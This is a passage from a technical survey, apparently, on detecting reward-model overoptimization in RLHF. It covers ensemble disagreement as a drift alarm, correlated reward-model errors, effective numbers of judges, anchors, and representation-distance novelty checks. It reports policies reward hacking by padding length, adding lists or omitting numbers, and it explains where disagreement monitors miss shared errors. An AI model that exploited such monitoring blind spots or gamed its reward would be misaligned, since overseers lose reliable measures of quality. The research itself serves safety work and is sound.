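The best-known evidence in favour of ensembles concerns a related use, in which disagreement changes the score that the policy is trained on. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the members' scores. Mean scoring takes the average. Worst-case scoring takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted scoring takes

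mean − λ × variance

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the rent-control example, worst-case scoring gives E 0.8 and F −0.5. With λ = 0.5 and the variance calculated by dividing by K, uncertainty-weighted scoring gives E 0.99 and F 0.5. If the choice is between E and F, the mean selects F and the other two rules select E. If G is also available, all three select G.

Coste and colleagues followed the setup of Gao and colleagues, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters, a policy with 1.4 billion, and ensembles of five reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters each. Human labellers usually agree only 60% to 75% of the time, so in half of the experiments they flipped 25% of the gold model's labels at random. They applied best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers per prompt and, separately, 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

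Under best-of-n, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75% with the flipped labels. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring showed no overoptimization with or without the flipped labels, but mean scoring overoptimized with them. In reinforcement learning, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) prevented it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent it, and the policy then improved much less.

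These results show that ensembles can make training safer, but they are only indirect evidence that disagreement would work as an alarm. Mean scoring also helped, even though it ignores disagreement, so part of the benefit comes from averaging out the members' separate errors. A signal could also be good enough for a penalty but much too noisy for an alarm. If a penalty wrongly lowers the score of a good answer, the policy can usually find another one, whereas a false alarm may end a training run that was going well.

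During reinforcement learning with mean scoring, the variance within the ensemble nearly tripled when the labels were clean. When a quarter of the labels were flipped, it started much higher and rose about 2.5 times. Disagreement therefore increased as the policy exploited its reward model, as it must if it is to signal drift. But the experiment did not establish whether the increase came before the turning point, or how much the variance would rise in a run where the policy did not exploit the reward model. Because the variance started higher with noisy labels, a threshold chosen for one set of labels may not suit another.

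With uncertainty-weighted scoring on the noisy labels, the ensemble's variance rose only about 20%. This run can't serve as the missing healthy run, because the policy was being trained to keep the variance low. Once an ensemble's disagreement is part of the training score, it is no longer an independent alarm. A developer who wants such an alarm as well needs to keep at least one reward model out of the policy's training.

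Banerjee and colleagues instead multiplied the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy by the ensemble's variance for each output. They trained 80 small policies this way and 80 the ordinary way, and a larger reward model judged the results. The share of policies that ended up worse than the reference policy fell from 29% to 5%, while average quality hardly changed (0.34 against 0.31, a difference within chance).

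It is hard to tell how much of that improvement came from knowing which outputs were uncertain. The new method probably also applied a much stronger penalty overall, since the ordinary method has a penalty weight of 1 in the published algorithm and the variances on benchmark answers averaged above 4. A policy that stays closer to the reference policy has less opportunity to become worse than it. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary method a penalty of the same average strength. The accompanying proof that the method lowers risk assumes that errors average zero and are independent across outputs, which rules out shared errors.

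### Does disagreement predict error?

A direct test must compare an ensemble's disagreement on each output with the size of its error there. Gleave and Irving did this with summaries of Reddit posts. They trained one reward model on the full set of human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth, as later researchers did with gold models. They then trained ensembles on a smaller set of comparisons, labelled according to those predictions, and measured how far each ensemble's predicted probabilities were from the first model's.

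The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. If the two quantities were jointly normal, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that about 62% of the comparisons with above-average error also had above-average disagreement, compared with 50% by chance. Disagreement was therefore a poor guide to which predictions were wrong, even though the predictions were well calibrated on average: when a model gave a summary a 70% chance of winning, it won about 70% of the time.

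Gleave and Irving also tried using disagreement to choose which comparisons to have labelled. If disagreement shows where a model lacks knowledge, labels for the comparisons with the most disagreement should improve it most. After 4,096 labels, models trained this way were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games had found a benefit in about three-quarters of tasks. Those models were trained from scratch rather than from a shared pretrained model. This difference fits Gleave and Irving's explanation but does not prove it, because the tasks were also very different.

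The test is from 2022, and its main model had only 417 million parameters. Newer results are more encouraging. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared more than a dozen methods on three collections of rated answers. For each method, they kept the half of the test answers with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured how well the reward model predicted the ratings of those answers. With a useful uncertainty estimate, the errors in that half should be smaller than in a random half. The table gives the mean squared error, so lower is better.

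| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate, random half | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Calibrated intervals (Pan and colleagues) | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

The ensemble beat the random half on all three collections, most clearly on UltraFeedback. But Pan and colleagues also report R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain, and from the two figures we can calculate how much the ratings in each half varied. On UltraFeedback their variance was about 3.4 in the random half and 1.3 in the half the ensemble selected. The ensemble had picked answers with more similar ratings, which are easier to predict. R² allows for this, and it rose only from 0.563 to 0.632. Some of that rise could also come from the ensemble's better predictions, since averaging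 several models improves accuracy even if their disagreement is uninformative.

Pan and colleagues' own method was the most accurate on all three collections, though only slightly ahead of the next best on HelpSteer (0.387 against 0.396). It replaces the single score with an interval. The reward model learns to predict quantiles of an answer's rating, such as the values the rating has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of falling below. The procedure then uses a held-out set of rated answers to decide how much of this predicted range the interval should include. With 999 held-out answers and a target of 90%, it calculates how much of the range each answer's interval would need to include to contain the true rating, and applies the 900th smallest of these amounts to all new answers. The width of the resulting interval is the measure of uncertainty.

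The method has a serious weakness for detecting drift, because its guarantee that 90% of intervals contain the true rating holds only if the new answers come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. A policy under optimization moves away from that distribution, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift could make the intervals unreliable. They say the method reduces reward hacking, but all their reported experiments use fixed data. The method is also trained on absolute ratings, which a panel that only compared pairs would not have given.

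*RewardUQ* compares a broader set of methods for building the ensemble, covering 20 heads, 8 LoRA adapters, 20 dropout samples and the Bayesian linear head. Each method gives every answer a score r and an uncertainty u, and the answer's range of plausible scores is the interval from r − βu to r + βu. A comparison counts as confident if the two answers' intervals do not overlap. In the rent-control example with β = 2, the interval for E runs from 0.7 to 1.3 and the interval for G from 2.7 to 3.3, so the ensemble's ranking of G above E counts as confident. The interval for F runs from −1.9 to 5.9 and overlaps both, so neither comparison with F does.

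The main measure rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones:

score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

T and F are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are how many of each are confident. If a reward model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, and 60 of the correct rankings and 5 of the 20 wrong ones are confident, the score is 60/84 − 5/36, or 0.58. If 15 of the wrong rankings are confident, the score falls to 0.30. A disagreement alarm would miss these confident mistakes.

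The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings but fell behind the 20 heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model fixed and train only what comes after it did much better when that model had already been tuned as a reward model, here on about 26 million preference pairs. When the starting model was a general-purpose language model, adapters and dropout did better, because they also adjust the model's internal layers. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to their greater overconfidence.

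A developer with a few thousand panel verdicts could therefore start from an existing reward model and add heads that take little compute to train, or train adapters if only a general-purpose model is available. If the existing reward model already favours long or flattering answers, all the heads inherit that bias, and their scores may agree closely on an answer that the panel would reject. The comparison could not reveal this risk.

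Gleave and Irving, Pan and colleagues and *RewardUQ* all tested on fixed collections of answers, none written by a policy optimized against the reward models under test. Most answers in such collections are fairly familiar, so disagreement varies little and its correlation with error may look weaker than it would during drift. But optimization could also weaken the correlation, because it favours whatever scores highly, including answers that every member overrates. The correlation in a training run could therefore be higher or lower than the published figures.

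### When the people themselves disagree

On a question such as rent control, a panel may simply be divided. Statisticians distinguish this kind of uncertainty, called aleatoric, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data. More verdicts would reduce the second kind but not the first. *RewardUQ* gives a standard way of separating them. If each member predicts a probability p that the panel prefers A to B, then

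total variance = variance of p across members + average of p(1 − p)

The first term is epistemic and the second aleatoric. Suppose all five members predict 0.5. The first term is zero and the second is 0.25, which is correct if half of the panel prefers each answer and the models have learned this. Now suppose two members predict 0.1, two predict 0.9 and one predicts 0.5. The average prediction is still 0.5 and the total still 0.25, but the first term is 0.128 and the second 0.122, because the models have not learned what the panel thinks. A single reward model that predicts 0.5 gives the same output in both cases, so its lack of confidence cannot be used to detect drift on contested questions.

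The separation is not perfect. When people disagree about an answer, their verdicts act like label noise, and in Coste and colleagues' experiments noisy labels raised the ensemble's variance from the start. With limited data, each member fits the noise a little differently. This is another reason to compare current answers with reference answers to the same prompts, since the topic is then equally contentious for both sets.

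Some methods combine the two kinds of uncertainty on purpose. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, each member predicts both a score and a variance for an answer, and one proposed measure is the largest variance any member predicts. A high value may be a sensible reason for caution during training, but it can raise a drift alarm just because the policy has started writing about divisive subjects.

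In a second set of experiments, Banerjee and colleagues asked language models to imagine a diverse population and return a range for how its members would rate the style of a text, with a wider range if they were likely to disagree. They treated a wide range as a sign of an unreliable reward. A text that half the population loves and half dislikes counts as uncertain by this measure, even if the model predicts that split exactly. They also used the midpoint of the same range as the true reward, so the experiment couldn't show whether wide ranges went with mistaken scores.

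An ensemble can also be designed to represent a group's differences of opinion. Such an ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the share of members that prefer A matches the share of people who do. If 60 of 100 panellists prefer A, three of five members should score A higher and two should score B higher. In an ensemble built to detect drift, all five members should instead predict a probability of about 0.6 that a panellist prefers A. Disagreement in a pairwise calibrated ensemble predicts disagreement in the panel, so it can be high even when every member is working as intended.

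A developer can create such an ensemble by accident. If one reward model is trained on the verdicts of the panel's tenants and another on those of its landlords, the two will disagree about rent control however much data each has. Splitting the verdicts at random, regardless of who gave them, largely avoids this.

To represent the panel's divisions and still detect drift, a developer could train several pairwise calibrated ensembles from different seeds and compare what share of the panel each predicts would prefer a new answer to the old one. If all of them predict about half, the panel is probably divided. If one predicts 20% and another 80%, the old verdicts do not determine how the panel would react. This method requires several ensembles instead of one, so in practice the developer would probably use heads or adapters.

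## When every reward model makes the same mistake

The five reward models agreed closely on the rent-control answer G, but they may all have overrated it. How much this matters depends on how often reward models trained on the same verdicts make the same errors, and on whether optimization leads the policy towards those errors.

### Twenty-five reward models with the same accuracy

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied this directly by training 25 reward models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, continuing a conversation helpfully, and summarizing news stories without factual errors. At each size, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch, identical except for the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text each model learned from.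 For each task, they then fine-tuned each of the five into a reward model five times, again varying the seed.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, they ranked pairs of Reddit summaries correctly 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between models. Differences appeared when the other models scored the summary that one model had rated highest out of 64.

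| Scored by | Random summary | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| The model that made the choice | 0.67 | 2.88 |
| Other models from the same pretraining run | 0.67 | 2.63 |
| Models from different pretraining runs | 0.67 | 2.35 |

The apparent improvement shrank to 89% of its size when scored by models from the same pretraining run, and to 76% when scored by models from different runs. An ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed would therefore have revealed less than half of the overstatement that models from different pretraining runs did. The real share of the improvement is probably below 76%, because all 25 models learned from the same human comparisons and any fault in those comparisons would affect them all.

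During reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries became less alike, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models came from different pretraining runs. An alarm that uses disagreement between reward models to detect drift depends on this pattern.

Eisenstein and colleagues also combined reward models into ensembles of five and used the average score to pick the best of 64 summaries. A larger T5 reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the reference policy 90.0% of the time when the ensemble members came from different pretraining runs, 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 85.3% when a single reward model made the choice. Penalizing disagreement by subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from the average gave 89.5% and 87.2% for the two kinds of ensemble, so with reward models of this size the benefit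 came from averaging. The penalty helped slightly with the smallest reward models.

Reinforcement learning was a harder test for the ensembles. With the smallest reward models and a KL penalty of 0.1, the larger model gave the policies' Reddit summaries an average score of about −0.4, whether they had trained on a single reward model or either kind of ensemble. With a penalty of 0.01, the average fell to −1.78 for single reward models, −1.31 for ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds and −0.82 for ensembles with different pretraining runs. Varied pretraining therefore prevented about two-thirds of the decline seen with single reward models. When the reward models were either of the two larger sizes, scores from the larger model did not decline with varied pretraining.

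That last result is less reassuring because the larger model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. They found more reward hacking, so the larger model had apparently shared some of the ensembles' errors.

### Faults that ensembles did not prevent

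Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways the trained policies' outputs had moved far from both the reference policy's outputs and the human comparisons. In the conversation task, the share of answers containing a list rose to about 50%. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest stretch of text they shared with the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors. These changes appeared whether the policy trained against an ensemble with varied pretraining or against individual members.

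The growth in length fits Gao and colleagues' account of long answers, since people had preferred slightly longer summaries. The lists are harder to explain, because about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons contained one.

Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that all the members rewarded these faults, but their plots show what policies learned from each member, not how far the members' scores differed. For lists, only three of the five members produced policies that reached about 50%. If three members reward lists and two score them neutrally, the average score can still favour lists while disagreement might have risen. The evidence of agreement is stronger for length, which grew substantially with every member.

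They offer an explanation from earlier work on ensembles. Members tend to disagree about cases near the boundary between good and bad, but they can be too confident about cases far from the training data, where they may all extrapolate in the same way. Suppose five reward models add 0.010, 0.011, 0.012, 0.013 and 0.014 points for each extra word. A summary 150 words longer than usual gains 1.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.24. If the models' scores for an ordinary summary already have a standard deviation of 0.3 from other causes, and the two sources are independent, the total rises to just 0.38, a much smaller increase than the 1.8-point gain in the average score.

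Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained a process reward model for an AI agent that carries out household tasks in a text-based game. The model scores each action instead of the final result. Its training targets were based on how often attempts that included a given action succeeded, across 10,000 attempts at the game. When he optimized a 3-billion-parameter policy against this model, the success rate peaked at 82% and fell to 70% after step 400, while the process reward on validation tasks kept rising. He then trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping to detect the problem without measuring success, but all their scores rose during training too.

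The experiment involved no human raters, so biased human labels can't explain the shared error. The result rules out using a fall in one member's score as an alarm. But Choudhury reports the experiment in a single sentence and gives no figures for the spread of the scores, so it doesn't establish that disagreement among the members stayed flat.

### Why disagreement can fall as risk rises

Afrin and Shihab derive the relation between disagreement and error. Suppose J reward models score an answer whose true quality is q, and that their scores are already on a common scale. Model j's score is

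r_j = q + e_j

where e_j is its error. Assume that each model's errors average zero over the policy's answers to the prompt and have variance σ², and that the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. The error of the ensemble's mean score is ē, the average of the J errors. Its variance contains J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, each divided by J²:

Var(ē) = (Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²) / J² = σ²(1/J + ((J − 1)/J)ρ)

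Disagreement, D, is the average squared distance of the J scores from their mean. True quality is part of every score, so it cancels. What remains is the average squared distance of the errors from ē, which equals the average of the squared errors minus ē². Its expected value is

E[D] = σ² − Var(ē) = σ²((J − 1)/J)(1 − ρ)

The error variance of the mean and the expected disagreement always add up to σ². If each model's error variance stays the same, any increase in correlation moves error from the part that causes disagreement to the part that survives averaging. For four models with σ² = 1, the figures are:

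| Correlation ρ | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 |

When the models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the mean score has 3.7 times the error variance that it has with independent errors, but the models disagree only a tenth as much. Judged by disagreement alone, the less reliable ensemble therefore looks more reliable.

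Best-of-n makes the remaining error matter more. Afrin and Shihab prove that if errors are no more prone to extreme values than normally distributed ones, the selected answer's score is too high by at most √(2v ln n) on average, where v is the variance of the error in the models' mean score. For best-of-32, this limit is 1.3 points when the four models' errors are independent and 2.5 points when their correlation is 0.9. The loss against the best available answer can be up to twice as large.

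A training run can change both the size of the reward models' errors and the correlation between them. If only the size grows, disagreement between the models grows in proportion, and an alarm based on disagreement would work. But suppose each model's error variance rises from 1 to 4 while the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The error variance of their mean score then increases almost sixfold, from 0.625 to 3.7, while disagreement falls from 0.375 to 0.3. Errors could change this way if all the models extrapolate in the same direction as the policy moves away from the training data.

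Afrin and Shihab tested the formula on two real reward models. With a fitted error variance of 0.84 and a correlation of 0.65, the formula predicts a disagreement of 0.147, and they measured 0.176. Only rough agreement is expected, because the formula assumes that both models have equally large errors and that neither has its own offsets for particular prompts.

### How many independent models an ensemble is worth

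The correlation can also be expressed as an effective number of members:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

The effective size of an ensemble is the number of independent models whose mean would have the same error variance. As the number of models J grows, the effective size approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. If that correlation is 0.5, the ensemble's mean can never have a lower error variance than the mean of two independent models.

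Afrin and Shihab estimated the effective number for four public reward models, two built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. The four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent models, which implies a correlation of a little over 0.5.

Language models prompted to act as judges have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine judges from seven model families on classifying how pairs of sentences relate logically. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and a judge's answer counted as an error when it differed from the most common human label. The judges' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the nine judges equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation with independent judges of the same individual accuracy. Choosing models from different developers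 made little difference. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between judges from the same family, but the three most correlated pairs of judges each came from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.9.

Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are no more independent. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. The three averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which made them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges made from five much smaller open-weight models, each with two different prompts, averaged 63% accuracy but were equivalent to 3.75 independent judges. The leading models' errors correlated at 0.07 with the small models' errors. Adding five small judges to a group of six leading ones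 raised the group's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

This suggests adding models of very different ability to an ensemble, as well as models from different developers. But more independence does not guarantee a more accurate verdict. The three leading models reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote, while the mixed group of eleven reached 91.5%. To detect drift, a developer could use the more accurate models to score answers and the weaker ones only to measure disagreement. Changing the seed adds much less independence. When Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of one judge with different seeds, adding the second copy to the group raised the effective number by only 0.11.

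When the costly judgement belongs to a large group, its split of opinion may matter as much as its majority. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared the share of 32 language models choosing each label with the share of 100 people choosing it. On the three tasks, the models reproduced the 100 people's split as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar models raised this only to between 2.4 and 4.0, so adding more models would not make up for missing people. These were general-purpose models with no training on the group's earlier labels, and a reward model trained on a panel's verdicts might do better.

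The effective number also depends on what a developer wants to measure. When Li and colleagues measured how varied the errors of the same 32 models were, they found an effective number of 4.2 to 6.5, nearly twice the figure for reproducing the human split. Models can therefore make quite varied errors while their combined answer remains far from the human one.

An effective number measured before training may not stay valid, because it averages over ordinary answers and optimization searches for unusual ones. When Hossain and colleagues simulated errors concentrated in a small group of judges, measured correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable. A low average correlation therefore doesn't rule out a shared fault.

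### Why the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

A developer might hope to extract the shared error from the scores with a better statistic than disagreement. Afrin and Shihab's proof that this cannot be done without further information is short. Take any function h that assigns a number to each answer and averages zero over the policy's answers to a prompt. Add h to the true quality and subtract it from every model's error:

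new quality = q + h

new error of model j = e_j − h

The sum is still q + e_j, so every score stays the same. The errors still average zero, and the differences between them are unchanged. Both versions of the true quality fit the observed scores equally well, although the shared error differs.

Five reward models gave E and G, two of the earlier answers about rent control, average centred scores of 1.0 and 3.0, with very little disagreement about either. Suppose the policy writes the two equally often. Their true qualities could be 1.0 and 3.0. They could also be 3.0 and 1.0, with every model underrating E by 2 points and overrating G by 2. The scores would be identical in both cases, but the panel would prefer G in the first and E in the second.

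No calculation based only on the scores can distinguish these possibilities, whether it is the average, the spread, a trend over time, or the output of a classifier trained on scores alone. Adding more reward models doesn't help, because the same change to quality and error is possible with any number of them.

Developers need either outside information about quality, such as unit tests, exact answers or a few panel verdicts, or an assumption about how errors behave. Afrin and Shihab cite CARE as an example of a method built on such an assumption. It treats each score as a mixture of hidden quality and hidden shared influences, and can separate them if they have the structure it assumes. Perturbation tests rely on a simpler assumption, that certain edits, such as turning a paragraph into a list, should not change an answer's quality. If such an assumption is wrong, the scores alone may not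 reveal it.

### When the outside measure is also imperfect

An anchor, or source of outside information about quality, usually has errors of its own. Suppose a developer uses another reward model as an anchor and subtracts its scores from each ensemble member's to estimate that member's errors. Any mistake the anchor makes then appears in every member's estimated error, as if all the members shared it. If the anchor's errors are independent of the ensemble's and have variance τ², the estimated error variance of the ensemble's mean score is too high by τ².

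Afrin and Shihab's remedy is a second anchor. If the anchors' errors are η₁ and η₂, the developer can estimate the mean's error once with each anchor and multiply the two estimates together:

average of (ē − η₁)(ē − η₂) = Var(ē)

This works only if the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's errors, so that the other terms average to zero. In a simulation with a true value of 0.625, one anchor with an error variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, and two such anchors gave 0.623.

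Real anchors may not meet these conditions. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models, one based on Llama and one on Mistral, as anchors for answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the anchors' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so the anchors tended to rank answers in opposite orders. A developer concerned with contested public questions has mostly open-ended prompts, for which neither reward model could replace the panel's verdicts.

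The estimate that four reward models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones is also uncertain, because it relied on a single Llama-based anchor. The calculation would give 1.5 even if the four models' errors were fully independent, provided the anchor's error variance was 1.25 times each model's. If the anchor instead shared some of the ensemble's errors, subtracting its scores would hide them, and the true number would be below 1.5.

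Afrin and Shihab also tried to use anchor measurements to guarantee an upper limit on how much an ensemble could overrate the answer it selects. They measured 80 pairs of answers to mathematics problems, where an exact checker could be one of the anchors. The median estimate of the error variance was 0.017, but with so few pairs the method had to add an allowance of about 0.61 for sampling error. Every resulting limit reached the maximum the score scale permitted, so none was informative.

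The allowance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to 0.017, the estimated variance, would take about 100,000 pairs, far more than a panel could judge. With 3,000 pairs it would still be about 0.10, nearly six times the estimated variance. A few panel verdicts can reveal a large shared error, but this method cannot use them to rule one out.

### What ensembles and disagreement can still do

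Ensembles still reduce overstatement when their members share some errors. In one best-of-32 comparison, Afrin and Shihab replaced a single reward model with four. Measured against the Llama-based anchor, average overstatement fell from 1.19 to 0.80 with one small policy and from 1.27 to 0.69 with another. The loss against the best available answer fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The comparison changed both which reward models were used and how many, so it does not isolate the effect of ensemble size.

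A more careful audit on GSM8K used all 31 combinations of five reward models and judged quality by whether answers matched exactly. A 360-million-parameter policy wrote 32 answers to each problem. On 120 test problems, all five models together selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Overstatement fell by 0.107, with an interval from 0.080 to 0.139. No other way of combining the scores, including CARE and a penalty for disagreement, selected significantly better answers than the plain average.

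The audit covered only one task and one very weak policy. About 3% of the policy's answers were correct. The average of the five reward models selected a correct answer for 10% of the problems, while perfect selection would have reached 37%. The result supports averaging several reward models, but it is weak evidence of how much averaging would help with a large policy writing about public questions.

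High disagreement also remains informative. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the majority was right on 90.9% of items when all nine judges agreed and 63.1% when at least one dissented. The 681 of 1,000 items with a dissent included about 251 of the majority's 280 errors. Flagging every item with a dissent would therefore have detected errors with a recall of 90% and a precision of 37%.

Those items came from a fixed collection, and the figures could be worse after optimization, especially if training penalizes disagreement. The penalty discourages answers that only some members overrate, but not those that all of them overrate, so low disagreement at the end of such a run is weaker evidence of quality than equally low disagreement on ordinary answers.

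High disagreement is not always useful for choosing what to train on, either. Afrin and Shihab compared policies trained on the prompts with the most disagreement to policies trained on randomly chosen prompts. Across three pairs of runs, a separate reward model scored the high-disagreement policies 0.023 points higher on average, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.069, which is too wide to establish a benefit or rule one out. Gleave and Irving had also found no advantage in using disagreement to choose which comparisons to label. A developer with a small budget for new panel verdicts should therefore spend some of it on answers that all the reward models rate highly, because sending the panel only disputed answers would leave the models' shared errors unexamined.

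## Checking whether outputs have left familiar territory

When all the reward models in an ensemble extrapolate in the same direction, their scores stay close together while their errors grow. A developer may still be able to detect the cause by measuring how unusual the policy's answers have become, because a reward model is least trustworthy on answers unlike those it was trained on. This measurement uses the numbers that a single model computes as it processes an answer, so it needs no new human judgements.

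### How reward models cope with unfamiliar text

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of the premise in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They used a small public reward model trained on comparisons of English summaries, and translated the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The table gives averages over the three languages.

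| Source text | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model's confidence is 90% on a group of pairs and it ranks 70% of them correctly, the gap for that group is 20 points. Translating the summaries lowered the reward model's accuracy by 6.6 points, while translating the source texts lowered it by only 2.0. Unfamiliar answers therefore lowered accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did, which matters because optimization changes the answers.

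LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. With light damage, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With heavy damage, confidence collapsed too, and calibration was better than on intact text. They concede that the original preference labels may no longer apply to badly damaged summaries. The result for light damage matters more here because a policy changes in small steps, so a reward model's confidence may give the least warning just as a shift begins. But the experiment covered one small model, and neither translation nor random damage resembles what optimization does to text.

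To detect the shift, they used the energy score, which depends only on the two scores in a pair:

energy = −ln(exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)))

A higher energy is supposed to mean less familiar text. The AUROC was 0.73 for translated summaries, 0.63 for translated source texts and 0.77 when both were translated. But this detector would give the wrong result for drift under optimization, because raising the scores lowers the energy. Two answers with scores of 2 and 1 have an energy of −2.3. If training raises the scores to 6 and 5, the energy falls to −6.3, so the answers count as much more familiar. A useful novelty check has to use something other than the score that the policy is learning to raise.

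### Distance inside the model

Before a reward model scores an answer, it turns the answer into a list of numbers called an internal representation. Answers that the model processes in similar ways have similar representations.

1. Have the reference policy and the current policy answer the same held-out prompts.
2. Pass all the answers through the reward model and record the representation from which it computes each score.
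3. Calculate the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the reference answers' representations.
4. Calculate how far each current answer's representation s lies from that mean, using the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

The covariance matrix records how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together. In effect, dividing by it expresses distance in units of the usual variation in each direction.

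Suppose the representation has only two numbers, which happen to track an answer's length and its amount of detail. Over the reference answers, both average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, because long answers are usually detailed. The formula then becomes

D² = (x² + y² − 1.6xy) / 0.36

Answer H is long and detailed, at (1.5, 1.5), and answer J is just as long but thin, at (1.5, −1.5). Both are 2.1 from the mean in a straight line, but H's Mahalanobis distance is 1.6 and J's is 4.7. J's length and lack of detail are each unremarkable, but the reference policy hardly ever produced them together. A policy that has learned to pad its answers would produce many like J.

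This check uses the reference policy's answers in place of the reward model's training data. That is reasonable if an early version of the policy wrote the answers that the panel compared. If other models wrote them, the reference policy's answers may have differed from the training data from the start, and the developer should fit the mean and covariance to the pairs the panel compared.

Real representations have thousands of numbers. With 2,048 numbers, the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and a developer needs more than 2,048 reference answers to invert it. Many numbers in the representation also describe features unrelated to quality, such as the topic or the choice of synonyms, so an answer can be unusual in ways that don't affect its quality. Both problems are reasons to compress the representation.

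### Compressing answers to what the verdicts needed

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, build the compression into the reward model with a technique called the information bottleneck. The model has to squeeze each answer into a short list of numbers and compute the score from that list alone. Training maximizes

information about the verdict − β × other information about the answer

where β sets the strength of the squeeze. The model outputs a mean m and a standard deviation d for each number in the list, and draws the number at random from that distribution. Training charges it ½(m² + d² − 1 − ln d²) for each number. With m = 0 and d = 1 the charge is zero, because the number is pure noise whatever the answer says. With m = 2 and d = 0.5 the charge is 2.3 nats, or 0.23 after multiplying by a β of 0.1. A number carries information about the answer only if this improves the prediction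 of verdicts enough to cover the charge.

The bottleneck removes details that did not help to predict the old verdicts, but it cannot detect a shortcut that predicted them well. If the panel happened to prefer longer answers in most of its pairs, the list would include length.

Miao and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter policies against bottleneck and ordinary reward models, and scored the policies with a gold model. The gold score kept growing with the bottleneck reward model but fell late in training with the ordinary one. The bottleneck's compression seems to reduce accuracy very little. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which extends that work, the accuracies of the two kinds of reward model were within half a point in seven of eight comparisons on familiar kinds of pairs. On four other benchmarks, the bottleneck models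 were 0.4 to 6.2 points more accurate.

The 2024 paper found that many of the answers from overoptimized policies lay far from the reference answers in the compressed space. Its Cluster Separation Index measures this separation. To calculate it, a developer groups the current answers into clusters, finds the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest reference answer, and adds up these distances, weighted by the number of answers in each cluster. If 80 answers form a cluster whose centre is 0.2 from the nearest reference answer, and 20 form one whose centre is 3.0 away, the index is 80 × 0.2 + 20 × 3.0, or 76. If all 100 were in the nearer cluster, it would be 20. Because the index depends on the number of answers and the scale of the compressed space, it has no obvious alarm threshold, but a developer can track it over time.

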